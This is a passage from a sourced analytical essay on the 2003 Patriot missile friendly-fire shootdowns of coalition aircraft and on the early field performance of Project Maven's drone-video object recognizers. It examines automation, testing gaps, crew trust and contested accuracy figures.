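The jet meets all four conditions of the worldwide rule but fails two of the conditions in the narrower one. Before its descent, it would also have failed the worldwide rule because it was flying level. The narrower rule would miss a slow missile that the enemy had bought in secret. The Board thought this risk was acceptable in Iraq, and concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, and US Central Command, which ran the war, told UPI that no Iraqi aircraft took off during it. A real anti-radiation missile is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the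 track, although a crew on the third night could not have known that no Iraqi aircraft would take off.

The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented both its classification as a missile and the launch. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. Investigators found that some power failures in the IFF equipment might not trigger a cockpit warning, and they thought such a failure was the most likely reason for the missing replies. Without a warning, the crew would have had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

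The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, which contradicts an early theory in StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) that blamed the loss on a software flaw that made Patriot ignore friendly aircraft's signals. But the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and it may not have been able to if its whole IFF system had lost power. McCarthy points out in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) that the battery was left with only Mode 4 to identify aircraft.

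The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Board found that they had obeyed the rules of engagement, but that those rules did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that Patriot had misclassified. It also criticized the planning of the return route, which had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

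Some press accounts give a different label. Army sources told Riggs that the battery's radar showed the Tornado as a cruise missile, but he also writes in the same article that it appeared as a ballistic missile. The Board's label, an anti-radiation missile, is more reliable because the Board had the witness statements, and the Defense Science Board gives the same label.

Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause and that the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder was one of several contributory factors. Responsibility is hard to divide because a working transponder, tighter classification criteria or a longer wait before firing would each probably have saved the aircraft. While the transponder could have failed in any war, the criteria were poorly suited to the conditions of 2003.

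### The F-16

In the next incident, which UPI and StrategyPage date to March 25, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 flying near Najaf. The pilot fired on the radar and disabled it. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery was believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system, so the F-16 and the battery were each mistaken for an enemy. None of the published accounts reports a death.

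Much less is known about the F-16 case than about the shootdowns. StrategyPage reported that Patriot had tagged the F-16 as "hostile" but had not fired. It blamed the same software flaw, an explanation the British inquiry contradicted in the Tornado case. No official account specifies how Patriot classified the F-16 or whether the aircraft's IFF was working. UPI cited a newspaper report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery shortly beforehand, leaving the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the screens to check the track.

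Patriot batteries also locked on to other friendly aircraft without firing. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that more than a few aircrews had to maneuver hard and release chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, after a Patriot locked on to them. The crews also called radar aircraft for help getting the battery to break its lock. Patriot therefore treated more than three friendly aircraft as possible targets, though no public source gives a count.

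### The F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lt. Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* alongside his squadron commander. Near Karbala they came within range of Patriot batteries that had moved north with the invasion. Intelligence officers had warned their crews to expect missiles with chemical warheads there.

Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire.

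An E-3C radar aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the Navy. Patriot also tracked them but labeled them "unknown" because it had not matched its own tracks to those from the E-3C, so the friendly identification did not reach the track that the crews were watching. It is unclear from the public accounts whether White's transponder was answering. His father told UPI that even if it had failed, the squadron commander's aircraft nearby would also have had one.

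Patriot then labeled White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports, from Central Command's summary, that one battery notified the battalion command post of an incoming missile, and the command post also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front did the same and concluded that it and the unit it was protecting were the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because the batteries were the same kind of system.

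Riggs's sources said that the screens of Echo Battery, part of the battalion he had traveled with, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position. An officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers to operating status. Two interceptors then launched. White radioed that he saw two missiles and died six seconds later. The screens showed that a ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

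A soldier could have pressed a tab on the display to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors launched before anyone could check. CNA is more critical of the operator who gave the order, saying he had not examined the track data or monitored the information that identified the aircraft as friendly.

The second F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. Riggs reports that its symbol also changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha had orders to launch, but it was farther from the supposed threat and had more time, so its officers looked at the flight data and held their fire. The account relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the data that Echo had no time to read were good enough to reveal the mistake.

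Investigators disagree about what Patriot classified as a missile. CNA says that it misclassified the F/A-18 itself. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference between radars created a false missile track with no real object behind it. In Hawley's account, the interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Riggs's report that the missile label also moved to the other aircraft fits CNA's account somewhat better, but false tracks were common, and Riggs had seen them on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Central Command's summary gave no explanation.

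The question may never be settled. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs, so the investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

### Automatic or approved launches

Most accounts of the Tornado shootdown describe a launch by the crew. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, that they had a minute to decide, and that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Central Command also concluded that the crew fired. Neither mentions automatic mode. The Defense Science Board, however, describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic", and Hawley writes that the standby order after the shootdown let the system remain in automatic mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already using it. But both describe Patriot units in general, and neither says that this battery fired by itself.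 The official wording could loosely describe a crew that let an automatic launch go ahead, but it more naturally describes an operator approving the launch.

The Patriot battery did not fire at the F-16, although UPI reported that it was in automatic mode. If UPI was right and the system had labeled the jet a threat, the standby order could explain why the battery did not launch, or the pilot may have fired first. No published investigation confirms either explanation.

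The sources disagree most about the F/A-18. Central Command's summary says that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, and the AI Incident Database's entry says that an operator fired them. But Hawley, CNA and Riggs say that the order was only to make the launchers ready, and Hawley quotes it as "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. According to Hawley, the tactical director who gave the order either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in this mode.

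The automatic version is more convincing because it explains how an official summary could describe a launch order, since the officer's words had the same effect as one. It also fits the Army's response. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had failed to stop the engagement after launch. If he had deliberately ordered the launch, the order would have been the more obvious thing to criticize. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which gives no details.

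The three accounts of an automatic launch may share sources. Hawley worked on the Army's own review of the shootdowns, CNA's analyst briefed the Defense Science Board about Patriot, and Riggs relied on people in the units. The accounts are still more detailed than the summary, and they agree that a person gave the order that made the launch possible and that the computer then fired without anyone separately deciding to shoot.

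### Missiles hit and friendly aircraft lost

Patriot did well against Iraqi missiles. Central Command counted 14 fired at Kuwait, according to UPI. Patriot engaged nine, and Central Command claimed that all nine were destroyed. The others were heading for unpopulated areas. The Defense Science Board, using data from other sensors, counted eight successes and one probable success. It also counted 41,000 coalition sorties and up to 62 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American. The table combines these counts with the two shootdowns.

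| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many missiles threatening defended areas did Patriot engage? | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| How many of the targets it engaged were really missiles? | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| How many of the aircraft it shot down were hostile? | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| How many coalition sorties ended in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |

All four figures are correct, and a supporter or critic of the system could choose among them. Hawley reports the second figure as two friendly losses among eleven "ballistic missile engagements", although the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

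Real targets were rare, which accounts for part of the contrast. Friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, one error per million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. The same arithmetic applies to a recognizer that searches mostly empty ground.

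But the two shootdowns understate how often the software was wrong, because soldiers rejected most of its false reports. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. If there were only 200, and Patriot also correctly labeled all 14 Iraqi missiles, about 7 percent of its missile labels were right. Riggs's sources said that the day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and could fire on its own authority, but its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. According to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defense, after the second shootdown, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign.

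No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so every aircraft that Patriot tracked as a possible target was friendly or neutral. The war therefore provided no evidence about how well Patriot could recognize an enemy aircraft.

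## What Patriot's testing and training had missed or ignored

The newest version of Patriot finished an eight-month operational test in September 2002, according to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*. Six months later, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had labeled as missiles. Exercises and tests had already shown for years that American air defenses often failed to recognize friendly aircraft as friendly, and one Army researcher says tests had also exposed mislabeled targets. But the 2002 test did not recreate the war's crowded conditions, which probably made both problems worse.

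### What the tests left out

Much of the evidence from the 2002 test came from a simulator that fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. The testers had only one simulator, so they could test only one battery at a time, the Pentagon test office reported in 2004 in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The coalition sent up to 62 batteries to the war. An earlier test, in 1996, had included field exercises by a whole battalion and a live firing at several targets at once, according to the office's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*. That test took place at White Sands in New Mexico and Fort Bliss in Texas, far from the air traffic of an invasion.

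Testing batteries singly hides errors that arise between them. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested one to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Batteries close together might have picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time that a pulse takes to come back:

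distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a neighboring battery's radar pulse arrives 200 microseconds after a battery has sent its own, and the receiver mistakes it for an echo, the computer will place an object 30 kilometers away, even if nothing is there. Radars have ways of rejecting foreign pulses, so this example shows how the error could arise, not how often it did. John Pike, director of GlobalSecurity.org, told the magazine that the Army had never planned on so many batteries operating so close together.

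Postol's hypothesis fits Hawley's view that the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track, but it doesn't fit the Tornado well, because that aircraft's own descent matched Patriot's criteria for a missile.

The magazine also reported that the Defense Science Board thought Patriot was "overdeployed". The published summary does not include that view. The board cited the number of batteries to argue that even rare errors could lead to shootdowns.

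Counting shootdowns in a test would have revealed little because they were so rare. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. A test with 500 friendly sorties and the same error rate would have had about a 2 percent chance of producing even one simulated shootdown. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,500 sorties without a shootdown, more than any realistic test could include. But testers can count the more common errors that come before a shootdown, such as unanswered identification queries and wrong labels that the crew corrects. If such errors occurred in 1 percent of sorties, a test with 500 sorties would produce about five.

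Tests also leave out the long waits of a real shift, and a crew that knows a test event is about to begin has no trouble staying alert. In an email quoted by Hawley, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss after the war, described a Patriot crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### What exercises and tests had already shown

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on a 2003 briefing about friendly fire by the Army's Center for Lessons Learned, before the Army had released any investigation. According to the briefing, past exercises and tests in Southwest Asia had shown that air defenses positively identified too few aircraft because there were "too many points of failure." One was that aircraft transponders jammed when they received too many identification queries. Each additional radar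 that queries an aircraft adds to that load, so a weakness seen in an exercise could be expected to get worse in a war with dozens of batteries.

Philip Coyle, the former head of operational testing, told Government Executive that joint tests as early as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defenses tried to tell friend from foe. In an official 1995 report, he had attributed problems in recent tests partly to the services' different message formats, terminology and methods of matching one radar's tracks to another's. In 2003, a radar aircraft identified Lt. White's F/A-18, but the identification didn't reach the Patriot crews because the tracks hadn't been matched.

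The Defense Science Board similarly found that Mode 4, the encrypted identification signal, had performed "very poorly" in the war, and that this was no surprise after many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never won enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were much weaker than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

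These sources are strong evidence that the military knew about the identification problem, although none of them gives a percentage. They are weaker evidence that it knew Patriot would confuse a jet with a missile, because the warnings about identification were not warnings about that error. An aircraft that does not answer a query is only unidentified, and in Iraq it became a target when the computer classified it as a missile. Better identification would still probably have prevented the shootdowns.

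The main evidence that testing had given warning of Patriot's errors comes from Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), which reviews the Army program meant to fit equipment, staffing and training to soldiers. It reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified some tracks, that developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and that the Army did not change crews' training or procedures to deal with it. Hawley does not name the tests, say how often the errors occurred or specify whether the software had mistaken aircraft for missiles.

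The test office's published entries neither confirm nor contradict him. According to its 1998 entry, an upgrade to Patriot's classification equipment, which gave the radar finer detail in range, passed a developmental test that May, and the Army then decided to field it. Developers were therefore working on classification, but the entry does not describe the errors that had prompted the upgrade or give the number that remained.

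Public discussion of the 2002 operational test focused on problems with firing interceptors. FlightGlobal listed a failed launch generator and a software fault in a pre-launch check. Defense Daily's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* described a test in which one interceptor hit its target and a second failed to launch, and reported that defense officials were satisfied the Army had solved such problems before deploying the system. The test office noted that Patriot fired PAC-3 interceptors in quick succession in Iraq, which it had not managed in the operational test.

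In its assessment of the war, DOT&E called Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles highly effective and consistent with its earlier report to Congress. It left out the three incidents with friendly aircraft because they were under investigation, but said that Patriot, like all defensive systems, needed significant improvements in identifying "friend or foe". A year later, it still did not have enough data to evaluate Patriot's combat performance comprehensively.

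### Hawley's explanation

Hawley traces the trouble to Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him its rules came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where missiles share the sky with friendly and civilian aircraft. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found the rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

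Ballistic missiles changed that because they leave crews too little time to work through each step. Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came away confident despite anecdotal reports that the system had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

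He calls the underlying mistake "undisciplined automation". Designers automated functions and left the crew to handle whatever the computer could not. They paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how they affected the reliability of the final decision. In automatic mode, the main leftover task was to notice a wrong label and stop the launch. This is hard because it comes up rarely and without warning, and the operator has to understand the situation before acting.

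The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, according to Hawley, who had access to its classified reports. Crews practiced reacting quickly and trusting the system. The Army's 2003 briefing supports part of this account. In it, the Army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened.

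Hawley also blames the way Patriot was evaluated. Testers looked mainly at hardware and software and treated the soldiers' performance as secondary, something questionnaires could cover, but a questionnaire cannot reveal a mistake that the operator never noticed. The testers also assumed that crews would make up for the software's known classification errors, but never tested this.

The danger to friendly aircraft can depend heavily on how often crews catch the software's errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the software labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If crews catch 99 percent of these errors, one aircraft in 100,000 is in danger. If crews have learned to trust the label and catch only half, the figure is one in 2,000 with the same software. A test that scored only the software, or only the missiles it destroyed, would give both crews the same result.

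Faults in training were also easier to leave uncorrected than faults in equipment. When an Army test exposes an equipment problem, the program manager has to submit a plan for fixing it before the Army releases the equipment to units, and an independent evaluator checks progress. The evaluator of a later Patriot test concluded that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. It could report a problem to them, but they did not have to respond.

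### How far his evidence goes

Hawley's team worked on the shootdowns in the summer and fall of 2004. Vane had asked them to explain how the Army had reached the point where such incidents could happen, not to reconstruct each one again. They read the investigators' documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. From this, they built a causal diagram that runs from design decisions through training to the crews' trust in the system. The diagram is plausible, but the team did not compare crews with different training or measure how often crews accepted wrong labels.

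Other inquiries support its main points. The British board also found that training had taught the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were a poor match for the war, and recommended giving operators more control. But these inquiries covered the same few events and used overlapping evidence, so they are not independent tests of the theory.

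The crews in Riggs's account held their fire on most false missile tracks, so they evidently knew that the screen could be wrong. This is some evidence against the claim that crews trusted Patriot without question. Hawley's explanation better describes what happens when a crew under apparent attack has only seconds to decide than how crews regarded the system in general.

The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley says they decided in less than 10 seconds, while the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. A minute may be long enough for a well-trained operator to check a track's speed and height. In 10 seconds, training would help much less, and preventing the error would depend mainly on better software, working transponders or rules that barred the launch.

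Hawley's warning, in a 1992 paper, is impressive but hard to assess. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But the paper was unpublished until he and two colleagues issued a version in 2005, after the shootdowns. He acknowledges that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of errors automation will cause and poor at predicting when or how often, so the Army could not have learned from the paper how many shootdowns to expect.

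Hawley also criticizes his own profession. The program's reviewers kept assessing displays and controls long after the crew's main job had become supervising a computer. He says signs of the crews' difficulties had begun to appear in earlier test results, but the program's assessments never discussed weak human control or inadequate training as causes. When problems surfaced, people involved in development tended to call them isolated training matters to be dealt with later, and mostly never dealt with them.

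### What changed after 2003

Keeping launchers on standby had not saved White, and after the war the Army added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it has the same effect as standby but lets the launchers stay ready, because the system will not fire at a track until an operator explicitly agrees.

If the accounts of an automatic launch are right, Weapon Safe would probably have saved White, since readying the launchers would no longer have been enough to fire them. It would have done less to protect the Tornado if, as the official accounts suggest, the crew chose to fire, because a crew that believes the label will also approve the launch.

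Other changes addressed trust in the computer's labels. The Army revised the chain of command so that more people review a decision to fire, and it tested a larger battalion command post to take over decisions from the two soldiers in each battery's control station. Instructors now teach crews to question the labels and use incidents like those of 2003 in training. In 2017 Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. The Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot launch.

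The changes in training were smaller than he had wanted. His team and the Army's air defense school demonstrated a course in which soldiers practiced difficult cases under expert instructors. Units were allowed to buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which he considered more important. Training did not get much longer, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they were proficient.

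Later testing gave little sign that the changes had solved the problem. The first major test of software meant to correct the faults of 2003 followed a training period that ran from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' side of the test, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still far too frequent, but he gives no counts. The crews had not reached their training goals before the test began, and the testers rewrote some events to suit the crews, so the results cannot separate the software's faults from the effects of poor preparation. According to Hawley, his team came under great pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes.

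Another software test, which ran from November 2009 to July 2010, left out two planned phases, one on sustained operations and one on working with other systems, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*. The test office approved the changes to the plan because the new software differed less from the previous version than the office had expected. Without those phases, however, the test could not show whether crews stayed alert over long periods or whether Patriot shared tracks reliably with other forces, two of the main concerns after 2003.

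An Army evaluation of the first of these software versions concluded that it demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon test office, said the same about what was then the most recent Patriot test, in a comment Hawley quoted in 2011. In 2017, Hawley wrote that tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the test script. These accounts don't give error rates from before and after the changes, so they don't show whether such incidents had become rarer.

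The *Gettysburg* shootdown of December 2024 does not settle the matter either, because the cruiser's crew were using a different air defense system.

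## Maven on drone video: Somalia, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Project Maven's recognizers learned from drone video that people had labeled, whereas Patriot's engineers wrote its classification rules by hand. Their first job was to mark people, vehicles and buildings for analysts already watching the video, not to help soldiers decide within seconds whether to fire. Much of what the public knows about how well the recognizers worked comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reviews of it and interviews with her.

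### The demonstration that won approval

By the mid-2010s American drones were filming far more video than anyone could watch. US Central Command collected about 700,000 hours of it in 2017, by one estimate cited in *Big Data at War*, a Modern War Institute article co-written by Gen. Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. In Baghdad in 2016, a senior Pentagon official asked who was analyzing the video from small drones and learned that nobody was. Even five people watching a screen all day missed a lot, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

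Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out objects in pictures. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a Lawfare review of Manson's book, describes the demonstration that followed. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, was impressed and formally approved the project in April 2017. Manson also mentions a presentation in which labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" popped up over a chase scene from a James Bond film.

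The demonstration showed that commercial software could pick out an object in drone video, but it was not a test. Published accounts give no detection probability or false alarm rate for it, so we can't calculate how far performance fell between San Francisco and Somalia. It was also easier than the real job, because analysts needed several kinds of object marked, and a live feed can show empty ground for hours, which increases false alarms. The film clip was easier still, because a motorbike in a chase scene fills much of the picture, while one filmed from a drone may cover only a few dozen pixels.

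### From labeled frames to boxes on a screen

To make training data, labelers took still frames from drone video and marked and identified the objects in them. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that people had labeled more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. The team drew on thousands of hours of archived video from drones in the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). At 30 frames a second, 150,000 consecutive frames would cover only 83 minutes, so the labelers presumably took scattered frames, since neighboring frames are nearly identical and add little to the training.

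Allen explains that the set had to be large because drone video varies in altitude, viewing angle, resolution and the number of objects in view. If the team wanted examples of five levels of each, 150,000 images would provide 240 for each of the 625 combinations. If the images also had to cover five kinds of landscape, by day and by night, there would be only 24 for each combination. A set of that size can therefore contain very few images that resemble the video from a particular drone on a particular day.

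Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018) that four startups trained networks on the same images and each came up with a different algorithm. During training, such a network receives a frame and proposes boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A program compares these boxes with the ones people drew, adjusts the network to reduce the differences, and repeats the process with other frames.

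In the field, the network ran on the computers that received the drone's video. It drew a box around each object it detected and labeled the box with a category and a confidence level. Another program, Minotaur, calculated each object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Most early users saw the boxes in the software they already used to watch drone video. In 2018, Cukor began work on a dedicated display, which became the Maven Smart System.

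The first version judged every frame separately, which made the boxes flicker. If a network recognized a truck in 80 percent of frames, with random misses, the box would disappear and come back about five times a second in video running at 30 frames a second. If it mistook a rock for a truck in 3 percent of frames, a box would flash on the rock about once a second. Engineers can reduce flicker by linking boxes from successive frames and showing only those that persist. Shanahan said in December 2017 that Maven did track objects, so either the team added this step after the first complaints or the tracking did not work well enough to prevent them.

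### First use in Somalia

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The armed services were also resisting the project, and somebody on the team knew a commander in Somalia. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson writes that Cukor pushed the military to use "minimally tested systems" in war, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and teach troops to trust them.

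Shanahan told OTH in mid-November 2017 that the algorithms had just gone through testing and validation, and that special operations units in Africa would receive them within three weeks. He gave no test scores. He said the team expected imperfect results, but predicted that for the first couple of months analysts would keep staring at their screens out of habit while the software identified objects "perfectly well".

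The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using Maven. The software labeled clouds as flying school buses, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The boxes it drew around objects flickered, and it marked so many things that it distracted the people watching. Kraus writes that the operators found it useless and disconnected it, and quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet".

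Some of the trouble came from the computers and the display rather than from recognition. The team had to install the algorithms on older military computers with strict security rules, and they did not work well together. The display also needed changes, including a decision on whether to mark a person with a box or a colored blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. Cukor's team sent somebody who understood the analysts' work to sit with them, help out and persuade them to try again. Over time the operators found that the software could sometimes help them by detecting people and vehicles, but Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

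Clarke's article supports this. He writes that early detections were around 50 percent accurate, with many false detections, and that the software had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. His command supplied the first users and supported the project, so he had little reason to make the software look worse than it was.

### The claim of 80 percent

Public accounts of the project were much more favorable in December 2017. Government Executive reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time a few days into its first trials, and about 80 percent after just over a week and six updates. The figures probably came from the project itself, since Shanahan is the only official quoted in the article. Allen wrote the same month that the technology was "getting strong praise" from its military users.

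It is not certain that these figures describe Somalia. The article places the trials at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Shanahan had told OTH that the first units were in Africa. But his description of the place fits Somalia. He said it had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training video, which came from the Middle East. The simplest explanation is that the reporter or the Pentagon obscured the location, though there may have been two early deployments.

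Both accounts can be true even if they describe the same deployment, because their figures may count different things. Kraus's figure is a precision. The 80 percent may be the share of correct labels among the real objects the software found. Suppose 100 people, cars and buildings appear in an hour of video. The software puts boxes on 90 of them and labels 72 of those correctly, or 80 percent. It also draws 100 boxes on clouds, bushes and shadows, so only 72 of its 190 boxes, or 38 percent, are right.

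The difference could also be due to timing, if the 50 percent estimate describes the software's first days and the 80 percent estimate describes it after its updates. But Kraus places the wrong detections after the operators had begun to find the software useful, and Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years. The updates may instead have suited the software to the few places that one unit was filming that week, so that its score fell again when the drones flew elsewhere.

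The two figures cannot both be true if they give the precision of the same boxes in the same week. Without a definition of "correctly", the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how useful the software was. Analysts have to deal with every box on the screen, so the lower figure describes their experience better. The project published no score from before the deployment, so neither figure can show a drop from testing. Shanahan blamed the early errors on the unfamiliar landscape, which is plausible, but the software might have scored 60 percent even on new video from the Middle East.

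### The person in the bushes and the shepherd

During a live American raid, the software also marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson told Hendrix that by then even the person who was supposed to promote Maven to the unit had thought it would never work.

The software could have made this find even with poor precision, because a recognizer with a low threshold reports more hidden people and also more empty bushes. To judge the detection, a reader would need to know how many other bushes the software marked that night and how many hidden people it missed in other raids. Even if most warnings are false, an extra warning can be useful to troops approaching a building, provided somebody has time to check them.

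American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the recorded video, it detected the man in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

The comparison favors the software because the team tested it on a case in which the human analyst had been slow and may have been concentrating on the target. Software that processes 30 frames a second can also easily do well on speed of first detection. If each frame were an independent attempt, a network that recognized the shepherd in only 10 percent of frames would have a 96 percent chance of marking him at least once in the first second. By the same arithmetic, a network that mistook a bush for a person in 1 percent of frames would almost certainly produce a false alarm within 40 seconds. The published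 accounts omit how many other boxes appeared in the replay and how long the box stayed on the shepherd.

The case still suggests that the software could usefully warn of bystanders before a strike, when analysts are watching a small area and can dismiss a false warning in a few seconds. One member of the Maven team made a much larger claim after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Kraus quotes him as writing that they would have lived if Maven's software had been put on drone video feeds without delay. Maven played no part in that strike, so the claim is a guess. Software that marks people also cannot establish whether the person or car under attack is a legitimate target.

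Both success stories reached the public through Manson's book. Pollard, in *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, notes that Manson drew on more than 200 insiders and opponents, and on internal documents and emails. Kraus praises Manson's neutrality but cautions that she may sometimes have received a curated view, because leaders of military projects generally try to control information about them. Outsiders can do little to check her account because the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years.

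A curated account would probably exaggerate the successes, so the failures are easier to believe. But the people who built Maven also had some reason to talk about its bad start. Cukor argued that unready software should be used because it would improve in the field, and a poor first version makes that argument more convincing. The school buses may be a memorable example of an uncommon error. The estimate that about half of the detections were wrong is better supported, because Clarke's article gave a similar figure years before the book appeared.

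### Afghanistan and the Philippines

Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many potential users remained reluctant. This spread is evidence of demand from commanders and the project's energy, but not of how well the software worked. In Afghanistan the software labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Such mistakes are understandable in pictures taken from above, where a small tree can have a similar shape and shadow to a standing person. If each pixel covers 10 centimeters of ground, the person may fill only about 5 by 15 pixels.

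The Economist's reviewer reports that models with "70% success rates" in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines. The reviewer attributes the drop to the background, because people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

As a made-up example of how this could happen, suppose a person has a brightness of 60 in the video and dusty ground has a brightness of 150. The person is 60 percent darker than the ground, with a clear outline and a visible shadow. In front of jungle with a brightness of 50, the same person is 20 percent brighter than the background, and his shadow disappears among the leaves. A network that had learned to detect small dark shapes on pale ground would miss him, even though an analyst might still recognize him by his walk.

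The review does not define "success rate", give the number of images or people, or name whoever measured it. The meaning matters, because different measures would point to different causes:

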